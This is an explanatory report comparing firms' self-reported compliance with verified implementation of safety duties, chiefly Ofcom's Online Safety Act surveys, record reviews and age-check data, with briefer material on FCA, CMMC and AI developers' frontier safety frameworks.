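# Self-assessment versus verified implementation of safety duties by regulated firms and AI developers

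## What is the difference between saying a safety duty is met and showing it?

A safety duty is a rule that requires a firm to protect people from harm its product or service could cause. A self-assessment is the firm's own judgement of how far it has met that duty, given in a survey answer, a score or a report. Verified implementation means that someone other than the firm has looked at evidence and confirmed that the required measure is in place and working. The implementation gap is the difference between what the firm says it has done and what the verifier finds.

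Regulators rely on self-assessment largely because they oversee far more firms than they can inspect. More than 100,000 sites and apps fall under the UK's online safety law, according to the *Online Safety Business Survey Research Summary* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. For many of these firms, the only evidence an authority holds is likely to be the firm's own word.

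### Three settings

The UK Online Safety Act became law in 2023 and covers services where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. Providers must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Ofcom explains in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025).

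US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must apply 110 cybersecurity requirements and have scored their own compliance. A newer programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), adds outside checks for some contractors.

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies called frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply at each level. They usually also publish a system card with each new model, reporting on its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer largely writes both the standard and the account of meeting it. Outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to publish, so it may have kept a promise without publishing proof.

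### From awareness to outcome

A firm goes through several steps before a safety duty protects anyone. It has to learn that the duty exists, understand it correctly, take some action it can report, document a process, and put a control in place. The control then has to work, and the harm has to decrease. A firm can answer honestly about the step it has reached, and a reader can still assume it has reached a later one.

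The duty to keep children off pornography sites is a convenient one to follow all the way up. Under section 81 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider that publishes pornography on its own service must use age verification or age estimation so that children are "not normally able to encounter" it. The method must be of such a kind, and the provider must use it in such a way, that it is "highly effective" at determining whether a particular user is a child. The duty took effect on 17 January 2025. (Pornography that users upload falls under a different part of the Act, with its own age-check duty.)

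Evidence of awareness is easy to get, because asking is enough. In the questionnaire for its 2026 business survey, Ofcom asked staff responsible for online safety whether they had heard of the Act before the researchers approached them. The answer shows whether that employee knew of the Act, but perhaps not whether the company's owners or engineers did.

Correct understanding is harder to establish. Respondents who had heard of the Act rated their own knowledge of it, from "not a lot" to "a lot", and everyone said whether they thought their platform was in scope. Both answers measure confidence. To find out whether a site's owner has read the duty correctly, a checker has to compare the owner's reading with the law and the facts of the site. The owner of a small site might assume that it has too few British visitors to count, but Ofcom takes a "significant number" of UK users to mean a number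 that is material for the service, which need not be large. The owner of an AI image generator might ban pornographic prompts in the terms of service and conclude that the duty does not apply, but Ofcom would consider the tool in scope unless its safeguards actually prevent it from producing such images. The useful evidence is the owner's written reasoning about scope, with the user numbers behind it.

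The next kind of claim is a reported action, such as "we have introduced age checks". It is useful as evidence only if it includes enough detail to classify the action, so the wording of the question matters a good deal. Ofcom first asked whether a platform had compulsory age checks, then which methods it used, with options ranging from ticking a box to uploading a passport photo with a selfie. The owner of a site with only a tick-box could truthfully answer yes to the first question, but under the Online Safety Act a user's bare declaration of age does not count as age assurance. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists seven kinds of method that could be highly effective, including photo-ID matching, facial age estimation and credit card checks. Debit cards are not on the list because a holder need not be 18.

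A documented process gives a checker something more concrete to examine. The provider must keep a written record of which age checks it uses, how it uses them and how it took privacy law into account, and must publish a summary of the part about age checks. Ofcom expects the record to be dated, to name any outside supplier and to explain how each method meets Ofcom's criteria. Providers should keep earlier versions for at least three years, so that a regulator can reconstruct what the firm believed it was doing at a given time. The record is good evidence that somebody thought the process through, but weak evidence of what the live site does, because an engineer could have switched off one of the checks last month.

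To confirm that the control exists, someone has to visit the site as a new user in the UK would. The age check should be at the entrance, or any pages before it should contain no pornography. Ofcom gives pornographic material visible before or during the check as an example of non-compliance. The visitor should also fail the check on purpose, because a site that lets in people who fail has an age check but no access control. Even a careful visit covers only certain pages on certain days, so a checker would want to repeat it.

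Whether the control works is a question about error rates. Ofcom's guidance has four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age under laboratory conditions.
- Robustness is how well it does so in actual use, with poor lighting, cheap cameras and children who borrow a parent's ID.
- Reliability means that similar inputs produce similar results and that the underlying evidence of age is trustworthy.
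- Fairness means that the method avoids or minimises bias against particular groups.

Facial age estimation illustrates why a method on the approved list can still fail. If laboratory tests show a significant risk that the software misjudges a 17-year-old by seven years, it will estimate some 17-year-olds to be 24, and a site that admits everyone estimated at 18 or over would let them in. Ofcom's remedy is a "challenge age". The site sets the bar at, say, 25 and sends anyone who appears younger to a second check of a different kind. A child could still hold up a photograph of an adult, and the usual defence against this is liveness detection, a test that a real person is in front of the camera. Showing that the check works therefore requires test results from both the laboratory and real use, and some record of attempts to get past it.

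Much of this evidence can come from the firm itself. Ofcom accepts tests by the provider, its age-check supplier or an independent body. Using a certified supplier may help a provider show that it meets the duty, but is not enough on its own. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) restates that the site remains responsible when a supplier runs the check.

The last step is to show that harm has fallen, and the evidence for that has to come from children's lives rather than from websites. The Act partly treats this as a separate question. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that section 157 requires the regulator to assess how services use age checks and, separately, how effective those checks have been. Ofcom's passive measurement of children's online activity is one suitable kind of evidence. Ofcom recorded visits by 8-to-14-year-olds to pornography services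 and matched those services to the type of age gate they had. The data need to cover many sites because a child turned away by one may try another. A provider could then have a faultless age check and comply fully with section 81 while children saw as much pornography as before. Outcome data are therefore better evidence of whether the policy works than of whether any one firm has done its duty.

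### Who does the checking

The same evidence deserves more or less trust depending on who gathered it and what they stood to lose by being wrong. The American CMMC programme, for example, uses every main type of assessor and, according to GAO, assigns them based on the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles.

In a self-assessment the firm judges itself. Contractors at CMMC's lowest level do this every year against 15 basic requirements. Ofcom's business survey was also a self-assessment, but an unusually low-stakes one, because Ofcom told respondents that their answers would stay anonymous and that it would not use them to assess compliance. That removes one reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to check before answering.

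An attestation is a self-assessment that a named person or firm formally affirms to an authority, often with legal liability if it is false. CMMC contractors at all three levels must affirm each year that they meet their requirements. The signature adds no information about the computer systems, but the risk of liability gives the signer a motive to check them more carefully before signing.

In a third-party assessment, an independent body examines the firm. At CMMC's middle level, contractors whose controlled information is defence-related cannot assess themselves; an accredited organisation must assess them against all 110 requirements every three years. An assessor is less independent when the firm chooses and pays it, as is often the case. Third-party assessment is also expensive. The department estimated that CMMC assessments would cost from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type,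 and small businesses raised many of the concerns about the cost of outside assessors.

In an inspection, the authority checks compliance itself. For the most sensitive contracts, the Department of Defense sends its own assessors, who check 24 requirements on top of the 110. Ofcom can inspect a public website without anyone's permission, and it can obtain information that isn't public by issuing an information notice, a legally binding demand for data or documents. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer such a notice. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had complied with its duties to keep children from pornography. While that investigation remains open, it is not evidence that Aylo did or did not comply.

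Ranking these types of assessor requires knowing which step each one examined. An inspector who reads only the written record has verified a document, and probably knows less about whether a site's age check works than the site's own engineers would after spending a month trying to fool it. The engineers' conclusion would still be a self-assessment, though. Verified implementation needs both an outside assessor and evidence that the control works.

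### Measuring the gap

A firm with both a claim and a verification result falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are for 100 invented pornography sites.

| | Verification finds a working control | Verification finds it missing or failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm claims to comply | 45 (confirmed claims) | 15 (overstatements) | 60 |
| Firm does not claim to comply | 15 (understatements) | 25 (admitted shortfalls) | 40 |
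| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The net gap is the share of firms claiming to comply minus the share that verification confirms:

net gap = 60% − 60% = 0

Of these 100 firms, 30 describe themselves inaccurately, but a regulator who saw only the totals would conclude that they were all accurate. Confirmed claims count in both shares and cancel out, so the net gap is the number of overstatements minus the number of understatements, divided by the number of firms. Here the two kinds of error are equal in number, so the gap is zero.

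The overstatement rate avoids the cancelling. It is the share of claimants that verification finds not to comply:

overstatement rate = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%

So one claim in four is false, even though the net gap is zero. The understatements don't offset this, because a child who gets through a broken age check is not protected by a working check on another service whose owner underrated it. An owner could easily understate compliance by misreading the duty as stricter than it is, or by not knowing what the supplier's software does.

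The net gap can also change while the overstatement rate stays the same. Suppose the 15 understating sites had no working control. Verification would then confirm 45 sites instead of 60, and the net gap would rise to 15 percentage points. The overstatement rate would still be 25%, because the results for the sites that claimed a control would not change. The net gap measures how inaccurate a sector's overall self-assessment is. The overstatement rate is the relevant number for deciding how much to trust a particular firm that says it complies.

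The overstatement rate is harder to obtain because it requires a claim and a verification result for the same firm. A regulator that surveys one group of firms and inspects another can estimate the net gap, subject to sampling error, but cannot determine how many firms fall into each of the four combinations of claim and verification result.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a claim to comply. Ofcom let respondents say that they had implemented the Act's safety measures "fully", "mostly", "partially", "minimally" or "not at all". If an analyst counts "mostly" as a claim, the number of claimants rises, and probably the number of overstatements too, even though no firm has changed its answer. The claim and the check must also concern the same standard. If a site owner says "we check ages" and an inspector finds that the check is not highly effective, both may be right, and counting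 the site as an overstatement would treat a difference in definitions as a false claim.

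## What do firms report when a regulator surveys and interviews them?

For Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026), the research company STRAT7 Jigsaw surveyed 125 employees of websites and apps and held 10 longer interviews between 2 February and 3 April 2026. Ofcom already has close contact with the services it considers riskiest. It wanted to know how the much larger number of other services were responding to the Online Safety Act, partly so that it could target its guidance better.

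### Who answered

STRAT7 Jigsaw drew up a long list of apps and websites, matched them to companies on LinkedIn, and looked for employees whose job titles suggested they dealt with online safety. It sent each suitable candidate a personal link to a 15-minute online survey. Respondents had to confirm that online safety was one of their responsibilities, alone or as part of a team. Their platform also had to be a search engine, carry pornography or let users interact.

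Because of how respondents were recruited, the percentages probably describe services that are better organised than average. A company where nobody is responsible for online safety could not take part, and a site whose owners keep their names off LinkedIn would have been hard to reach.

To get a variety of services, Ofcom required more than 25 companies in each of four size bands, from micro businesses with up to nine employees to companies with 250 or more. It also required more than 30 companies each from the UK, the rest of Europe and North America. Companies with at least 250 employees therefore make up at least a fifth of the sample, which is probably far more than their share of the 100,000-plus services under the Act. Ofcom did not weight the results, a common correction that counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. It also did not test whether differences between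 groups were statistically significant. Even with a random sample of 125, a result of 59% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

The company took more care over the questions, testing them in 10 cognitive pilots (interviews that check whether people understand a question as intended) and then in a trial run of 25 responses before collecting the other 100. It checked job titles against LinkedIn and looked for duplicate respondents, contradictory answers and people who had answered too fast to have thought about the questions. These checks can catch careless or fake respondents, but probably not sincere ones who are mistaken about their own platform.

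### What they said

Several of the percentages have different bases, because some questions went only to people who had given a particular answer earlier.

| What respondents reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the Act | 87% | All 125 |
| Thought their platform was in scope | 80% | All 125 |
| Had made changes because of the Act | 50% | Those who had heard of it (about 109) |
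| Had made changes because of the Act | 44% | All 125 |
| Had fully or mostly implemented its requirements | 59% | All 125 |
| Had assessed the risk of illegal content | 67% | All 125 |
| Had assessed whether children were likely to use the service | 53% | All 125 |
| Had a named person responsible for risk assessments | 72% | Unclear: all 125, or only those reporting an assessment |
| Checked users' ages | 83% | All 125 |
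| Used a method capable of being highly effective | 41% | All 125 |
| Used a method capable of being highly effective | 45% | Those with a minimum age (about 99) |

Respondents all worked on online safety, so it may be surprising that 13% had not heard of the Act or were unsure. Among the 87% who had heard of it, 80% claimed to know at least a fair amount about it. Only 52% had given "a lot" or "quite a lot" of thought to what it meant for their own organisation. Of all respondents, 46% agreed that the requirements were difficult to understand.

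One of Ofcom's aims was to test whether services understood the Act accurately, but the questionnaire contained no factual questions about the law. The closest question was "Do you think that your platform is in scope". Respondents answered it after describing a platform of a kind that the Act covers and reading a short description of the Act, yet 9% said no and 11% were unsure. Some of them may have been right to doubt it, because Ofcom's published routing instructions appear to let respondents continue even if they denied that their platform had any significant link with the UK, as long as it had some British users.

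The percentages were highest when Ofcom asked only whether services had a measure in place. Almost every service (98%) had a way for users to report or complain about content, and 94% had some form of content moderation, most often a combination of human moderators and automated tools. More than half (53%) aimed to act on complaints within 24 hours, but Ofcom did not ask how often they met that target.

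### Why more firms claimed implementation than change

In Ofcom's survey, 59% of services said they had fully or mostly implemented the Online Safety Act's requirements, but only 44% said they had changed anything because of it. The figures come from different questions. Ofcom asked whether the organisation had "made any changes to your platform due to the UK's Online Safety Act", with "No changes were needed" as a possible answer. It then asked, "To what extent do you think your platform has implemented the safety measures" in the Act. A dating app that had moderated messages and checked photo ID for years could truthfully answer "No changes were needed" to the first question and "fully" to the second.

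About 74 of the 125 services claimed full or near-full implementation, but only about 55 reported making changes. At least about 19 services therefore claimed implementation without reporting a change. The roughly 27 services that said no changes were needed could account for those 19.

A less reassuring possibility is that some respondents did not know what the Act requires. Only people who had heard of the Act received the question about changes, but everyone received the one about implementation, including the 16 or so who had not heard of the Act or were unsure. They may have known only the description given a few questions earlier, which mentioned protecting users from illegal content and children from harmful content, but not risk assessments or record-keeping. They might have thought of their company's moderators and answered "mostly". Ofcom also warns against reading too much into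 a lack of changes, since a service that has made none may already comply or may never have considered the Act.

### Risk assessments and named people

The answers about assessments come closest to measuring compliance with a legal duty. Ofcom says the Act requires services in scope to assess the risk of illegal content and whether children are likely to use the service. A third of respondents did not report doing the first assessment, and almost half did not report doing the second.

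These answers also cast some doubt on the 59%. About 66 services reported assessing whether children were likely to use them, so at least eight of the 74 that claimed full or near-full implementation had not reported this basic step. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a respondent meaning "mostly" literally or not knowing that a colleague in the legal department had done the assessment.

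The survey's wording could also have inflated the results. Ofcom asked respondents which assessments on a list their organisation undertook. The option for illegal content gave fraud and hate speech as examples but did not mention the Act, so a marketplace that reviewed its fraud risks every year for commercial reasons might have ticked it. Ofcom then asked when the last assessment took place, and the possible answers included "3-5 years ago" and "5+ years ago", which would be before the Act became law in October 2023. Most of the children's risk assessments, at least, were from the past year.

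Only 32% of all services reported assessing the risk from content harmful to children, but a service doesn't have to do so unless children are likely to use it. Only respondents whose platform had no minimum age, or one below 18, saw this survey option. Ofcom could not tell from the data which services had this duty, so the 32% might reflect poor or quite good compliance.

Ofcom's summary gives the figure for named people as 72% of services, but only respondents who had reported at least one of the three online safety assessments were asked the question. If the 72% is a share of that group, the share of all 125 services could be as low as 48%.

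### Age checks

The survey's largest contrast is in age checks. 83% of services said they checked users' ages, but only about half of those, or 41% of all services, reported a method that could meet the Act's standard of being highly effective.

The other half may not have been exaggerating. When Ofcom asked which methods "do you offer to check the age of users on your platform", the first two answers on its list were entering a date of birth and ticking a box, neither of which counts under the Act. Seven other answers appear to match the seven kinds of method that Ofcom lists as potentially highly effective. Two more covered inferring age from data about the user. In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, Ofcom later expressed serious doubts about how some popular social media sites do this.

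The 41% is not a compliance rate, because some services in that group may well not comply. A site that lets users choose between scanning their face and ticking a box still "offers" the scan, but a child would presumably tick the box. A site might also check only the people who upload material. In a separate question, Ofcom listed access to the whole platform, access to certain content and permission to share content as different reasons for a check. Finally, a face scan that could be highly effective might be badly set up.

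However, many of the 59% without such a method may not need one. The Act requires highly effective age checks on services that allow pornography or certain other content harmful to children, such as material promoting suicide. A site for reviewing plumbers, for example, may have no such duty. The Act also does not require a service to set a minimum age, or to use highly effective checks to enforce one it has chosen. The 45% figure for services with a minimum age therefore does not measure compliance either.

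Ofcom states that the research "was not designed to assess compliance with the Act's requirements" and that it cannot determine which measures each service should have had. The resulting uncertainty is very large. Suppose that 40 of the 125 services (an invented number) were legally required to use highly effective checks. Those 40 could all be among the roughly 51 services that reported a capable method, or all among the roughly 74 that did not, so the survey is consistent with every service that needed a capable method having one and with none of them having one.

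### What the interviews added

The 10 interviews took place by video call and each lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Ofcom again set quotas for type of service, location and size. The interviewers covered much the same subjects as the questionnaire but could also ask how a company had made its decisions.

Some firms described responses to the Act that would be hard to record in a multiple-choice survey. A pornography site with customers in several countries could not easily introduce age checks, for technical and resource reasons, so it temporarily closed its UK site while it prepared the changes. Another service moved its user forum to Facebook because it felt it could not afford the extra moderation. Both had made a substantial change because of the Act, but neither had built a new safety measure on its own service. If the forum owner had answered only that the company had "made changes", a reader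 might have assumed that it had hired more moderators.

Interviewees also explained why the requirements were hard to understand. Some found the guidance unclear, too long or too technical. Others thought the Act was mainly written for social media platforms and did not fit their business well, which might help explain the doubts about scope in the survey. Some interviewees were more positive and described the Act as a "gold standard" that other countries would probably follow.

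The interviews also gave more concrete detail about costs. In the survey, about a third of the services that had made changes rated the costs as high or very high, where "very high" meant a threat to the organisation's long-term survival. One interviewee put the cost of integrating outside platforms at $30,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 to $10,000 a month to keep using them. The interview figures are from a single case and rely on what the company told the interviewer.

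### Ofcom's caveats

Ofcom cautions that the sample was small and that organisations that thought they were falling short may have been less likely to take part. It also warns that those that did take part may have under-reported sensitive or non-compliant behaviour. Either bias would make services look better than they are. Ofcom adds that employees may have had to guess about work outside their own jobs, which could distort the results in either direction.

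Under-reporting could also affect how Ofcom grouped the services. Ofcom placed 48% of the sample in a category called "pornography or reported risk", which covered pornography sites, services that allowed users to post pornography, and services whose respondent knew of users encountering illegal content or of children encountering harmful content. About 40 of the 125 respondents knew of users encountering illegal content. A platform that hardly looks for illegal content is less likely to know about it, so it might end up in the category that sounds safer. Services in the "pornography or reported risk" category were more likely to have made changes (53%), but this could be partly because companies that look for problems also tend to act on them.

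The survey was anonymous, so Ofcom cannot compare a respondent's answers with its website. This means nobody can calculate from the survey how often respondents overstated their answers, no matter how many of the 125 services Ofcom has inspected for other reasons.

### Other regulators' surveys

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tested what firms knew about its Children's code, which sets standards for how online services likely to be used by children handle their data. Linkomies reported in *Are you ready for the ICO Children's Code and a new IC?* that three-quarters of the businesses surveyed were aware of the code. According to the ICO's *Children's code industry barometer* (2021), respondents were broadly confident that they understood it, but only 39% knew that it was grounded in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Around half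 wrongly thought that it covered offline businesses, and about two-thirds wrongly thought that it created a general duty to protect children from all possible harms on their service. Understanding improved in later rounds, but IFF's *An Industry Perspective on the Children's Code* still found both mistaken beliefs.

Knowing about the UN Convention probably has little effect on how a company treats children's data. Mistakenly believing that it has a general duty of care matters more, because the company then judges itself against the wrong standard. That standard is stricter than the real one, so the company might underrate its own compliance. Ofcom's questions about how much respondents knew could not have detected this kind of mistake.

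The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a much larger survey about its Consumer Duty, rules intended to make firms deliver good outcomes for consumers. The research company Ipsos surveyed 1,230 firms online and by telephone between 16 March and 9 May 2023, before the first deadline on 31 July. The survey was anonymous and, like Ofcom's, not representative. The FCA's *Consumer Duty firm survey* (2023) reports that the sample focused on sectors where firms seemed less engaged and prepared, and left out banks and building societies.

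Ipsos's *Consumer Duty* (2023) reported that 92% of firms had heard of the Duty and 86% said they understood their obligations very or fairly well. Almost two-thirds (64%) expected to comply with every requirement by the deadline, and another 23% expected to comply with most. With about three months left, only 25% had finished assessing the customer's experience from beginning to end, though another 58% had started, and only 44% had finished an implementation plan. The forecasts could still have been right, but many firms were counting on finishing a lot of work before the deadline.

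Ipsos also asked about responsibility in two ways. In answer to a yes-or-no question, 91% of firms said they had a named person or team responsible for meeting the Duty. When asked about progress on a list of tasks, 65% said they had finished nominating someone to oversee implementation and 21% said this was in progress. The questions differ a little, because the first explicitly allowed for a contractor or outside agency. Still, choosing between "completed" and "in progress" leaves a firm less room to judge itself generously than choosing between yes and no.

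Ipsos surveyed 634 different firms in September and October 2023, after the deadline. The FCA's autumn *Consumer Duty firm survey* reports that 74% had assessed whether their products offered fair value and 43% were having no difficulty with any part of the Duty. The FCA welcomed the improvement since spring but told firms they also needed to be able to provide evidence of what they had done.

The FCA later asked 23 payments firms for such evidence. It questioned the firms, requested documents and analysed the responses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA reviews payment firms’ implementation of the Consumer Duty* (2024). The law firm Freshfields reports that the FCA rated just over half of the firms as satisfactory and found that just under half had only partially implemented the Duty.

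In the spring 2023 survey, 58% of payments firms expected to comply with all the requirements and 28% with most of them. The result of the FCA's review is close to the 58% but far below the combined 86%. Neither comparison is reliable, because the samples were different and more than a year apart, and only the review included e-money issuers. But whether to count firms that don't report full compliance matters for Ofcom's survey too, because its headline figure of 59% also combines firms that claimed to have finished with firms that admitted they had not.

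## What did Ofcom find when it checked records, data and live services?

Ofcom could not match its 125 anonymous survey respondents to their websites, but it has examined other services using methods that rely less on what firms say about themselves. It has read risk assessments, used its legal powers to demand data, visited pornography sites and tracked which sites children opened. Each check covered a different group of services, so Ofcom cannot use the results to correct the survey's percentages.

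### Risk assessment records

Services covered by the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties must keep a written record of how they assessed the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also record how they assessed the risk of content harmful to children. In 2025 Ofcom requested and received 104 of these records. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" in how providers had carried out the assessments and kept the records.

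Nicole Nolan, who works on governance and risk management at Ofcom, described the review at an event held by Resolver, a company that sells online safety services to platforms. According to Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, Ofcom received 72 illegal content records in March and 32 children's records in July, more than 10,000 pages in all. Providers had little time to practise, as Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin 2* gives 16 March 2025 as the deadline for completing the first illegal content assessments.

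*New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten, says that almost all providers sent their records on time and that many of the records were of high quality. But 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible for the assessment. *Lessons in online safety*, a review by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that Ofcom's guidance says naming this person is necessary to meet the record-keeping duties. Nolan's figures show that 29% of illegal content records and 44% of children's records named the person. Only 56% of the illegal content records showed that anyone had reported the findings through appropriate governance channels.

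So about a third of the records (34%) had a name in them, whereas Ofcom reported from its 2026 survey that 72% of services had a named person. Subtracting one from the other gives 38 percentage points, which looks like an implementation gap but isn't one, for several reasons:

- The firms were different. The records came from providers that Ofcom supervises, and the survey covered a much wider range of companies, a fifth or more of them with fewer than ten employees.
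- The units were different. A provider could submit two records for one service, or records for several services, so one company's omission might count more than once among the 69.
- The survey took place at least six months after Ofcom had received the records. In between, Ofcom (2025) told providers that they would have to confirm the named individual in 2026, and some may have appointed one as a result.
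- The questions were different. Survey respondents said whether someone was responsible. Ofcom's reviewers looked for a name in a document. If a company's head of safety had run every assessment but nobody had written her name down, the company could truthfully answer yes in the survey and still fail the review.

The lack of evidence about controls is probably more serious than the missing names. Providers listed their moderation policies and workflows but often did not explain whether these worked or which harms they reduced. Katten reports that some relied on assumptions about how people were meant to use the service. Few had thoroughly used the risk factors they had identified, such as encrypted messaging, to work out how their own design choices might increase risk.

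Some providers also treated the absence of detected harm as evidence of low risk. This is a bad inference for a service that cannot see much of what its users do, and Resolver reports Nolan's advice that such a service should choose the higher rating. Ofcom notes that the safety measures that apply to a service depend partly on its level of risk. A company that underrates its risk may therefore conclude that it needs fewer measures, and then truthfully report that it has implemented all the measures it thinks it needs.

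A poor record can hide good practice as well as bad, and reading it more closely will not show which. Larger services seldom mentioned independent experts or law enforcement agencies, which surprised Ofcom because public information showed that some of these services worked with them. In the children's assessments, some providers grouped suicide and self-harm content together, apparently because their moderators handled both, and Ofcom could not tell whether the providers had assessed each one.

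Ofcom (2025) reports that it told 11 providers to do more work and that all of them sent revised records or extra information. It asked five to reconsider their risk levels. These figures do not give a failure rate of 11 out of 104, because the 11 are companies and the 104 are records.

### Data that services had to provide

For its July 2026 report on age assurance, Ofcom sent information notices to 32 services: 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. It asked how they designed, tested and monitored their age checks, and how much the checks cost. The answers still came from the firms, but the law requires them to be accurate and complete, and Ofcom asked for figures and settings rather than the opinions a survey might collect. The sample was not representative, and Ofcom did not name the companies when discussing their answers.

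The data showed that the 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. Every service offered at least one method that Ofcom lists as capable of being highly effective, most often facial age estimation.

But many services had set these methods up poorly. Just under two-thirds of those using facial age estimation had set a challenge age. Five of the social media services asked for an age check only when a user tried to reach adult content, and four of those five used facial age estimation without a challenge age. Two of the four dating services lacked liveness detection to catch photographs used in place of a live face. In its survey, Ofcom would still have counted any of these services among the 41% with a capable method.

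With an information notice, Ofcom can obtain only what the firm has recorded. Only six of the 32 services could or would say how many appeals against age-check decisions they had upheld, and several did not appear to be evaluating their checks regularly against suitable measures. Some that bought their checks from a supplier may not have examined the supplier's work closely enough. A manager at such a company could sincerely believe its checks were highly effective without any records to support or contradict that belief.

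Even the figures that services did record can be hard to interpret. On pornography services, the share of people found to be adults (or above the challenge age) ranged from 44% to 96%. A share of 96% might mean that few children tried to enter, or that the check let almost everyone through. Ofcom advises services to investigate when the share is unusually high or low, but does not treat it as a measure of effectiveness.

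The dating services show that a firm's data can look reassuring even when a control is failing. Between July and November 2025, they identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed an age check as being under 18, mostly through automated detection and otherwise through reports from other users. Taken alone, this figure suggests that hardly any children were getting in.

Ofcom compared this with data from Ipsos iris, which tracks the websites and apps that a panel of people use. In December 2025, 12% of online 15-to-17-year-olds visited at least one of the three dating apps with the most users, the same share as in May, before the duties took effect. Visitors in December spent an average of between one and four hours on each app, which suggests that some were getting past the age checks. The 0.04% could also mean that the services rarely noticed children once they were inside.

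The two figures have different denominators, so one can't be subtracted from the other either. The panel's December figure of 12% is about 14 of only 118 teenagers, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The panel data are good enough to cast doubt on the services' reassuring figure but not to estimate how many children got past the checks. Ofcom says the dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection.

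### How many children did social media services detect?

The other four social media services relied on age inference. Users state their age when they join, and a statistical model then uses their activity and account details to estimate whether they are adults or children. If the estimate is uncertain, the service may ask for a face scan or an identity document. Ofcom has never included age inference in its list of methods capable of being highly effective, partly because a child has to use the service for a while before the model has data to base an estimate on.

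An outsider cannot test such a model just by visiting the site, so Ofcom checked its overall results. It asked each service how many users it was applying its child protection measures to, and used that number as a proxy for how many users the service had identified as children. Ofcom then compared this number with its own estimate, based on several sources, of how many children used the service. It let the services explain their approach and clarify their data, in case they had counted something different from what Ofcom intended.

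The numbers did not always match, and in some cases the services' figures were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services "may have failed to detect a significant proportion of child users". It did not publish the size of the differences or say which services they concerned.

The main reason for caution is that Ofcom's estimates included children who used a service without logging in, while the services had generally counted accounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a video service protects 800,000 accounts and Ofcom estimates that 1.2 million children use the service. The shortfall is 400,000, or a third of the children. If 250,000 of the children only watch without logging in, the service has no accounts for them, and the unexplained shortfall is 150,000 out of 950,000, or 16%.

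Children who are not logged in may still be at risk. Two of the four services told Ofcom that they kept sensitive or harmful content from everyone who was logged out. If they did, they would not need to detect logged-out children to protect them, and a difference caused entirely by those children would not indicate a failure at those two services.

Other errors could make a service look better than it is. As with the net gap, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 200,000 of the 800,000 protected accounts in the example belonged to adults the model had misclassified as children, the service would have detected only 600,000 of the 950,000 children with accounts and missed 37%. A service is also supposed to protect users whose age its model has not yet determined, many of whom will be adults. A service that did this properly should probably report more protected users than it has children,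 so a consistently lower figure is more worrying.

The comparison therefore gives good reason to suspect that some of the models miss many children, but it does not establish how many. Ofcom told services that use age inference to replace it or add a listed method, unless they could show with reliable evidence that their own system was highly effective and met data protection law.

### Visits to pornography sites

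Age checks on pornography sites are easier to confirm, because anyone can visit the sites. As of June 2026, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography services had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the other 26 still showed pornography to anyone. Ofcom used traffic estimates from the data company Similarweb to draw up the list and checked sites by hand.

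All ten of the most popular services had age checks, but the 100 most popular are a poor guide to the rest of the sector. They make up about 0.5% of the adult sites likely to be covered by the Act and receive just over 20% of those sites' UK visitors. In a larger group of about 200, around 90% of high-traffic services had age checks, compared with at most 25% of low-traffic ones.

The number of top 100 sites with age checks can also change without any site changing its practice. It has fallen steadily since January 2026 because sites without age checks have become more popular and entered the list. A regulator that looked only at individual companies could find that each had kept its promise while the share of popular sites with age checks fell.

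Where a service places the age check also matters. Ofcom's code recommends an entrance page that shows no content until the visitor has passed the check, which it calls a front gate. Of the 19 pornography services that had received information notices, 42% used a front gate. The others showed blurred or clear images before the check and relied on the operator to make sure that none were pornographic. A count of sites with age checks does not distinguish between these designs.

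### Tracking children's browsing

To find out what children did when they met these checks, Ofcom installed software that recorded which websites and apps they opened. The nationally representative sample included 701 children aged 8 to 14, each tracked for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. This passive measurement avoids relying on children to remember visits or admit to them.

Ofcom found that 8% of the children, or about 56, opened a pornography service during their month. Half of those children visited only services with age checks. The other half visited at least one service where pornography was openly accessible, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw some. The children opened 257 different pornography services, of which 46% had an age check and 47% showed pornography without one.

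Of these visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, and Ofcom counted any page that was open for at least a second. The software did not record what was on the screen, so a "visit" could mean that a child had seen an age check and left. Ofcom thought that children who moved rapidly between sites might have been looking for one that would let them in. One 14-year-old boy visited 15 services in 25 minutes, going back and forth to Google, then stayed for a minute and a half on a site without an age check.

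Five of the children had also visited pornography services in an earlier phase of the study, before age checks were widespread. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced age checks, but four of the five visited more services than before. One boy who had used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 services. Five children are too few to support a national estimate, and Pornhub stopped accepting new UK registrations in February 2026, during the second phase. Still, their behaviour is consistent with checks working on individual sites while other sites were easy to find.

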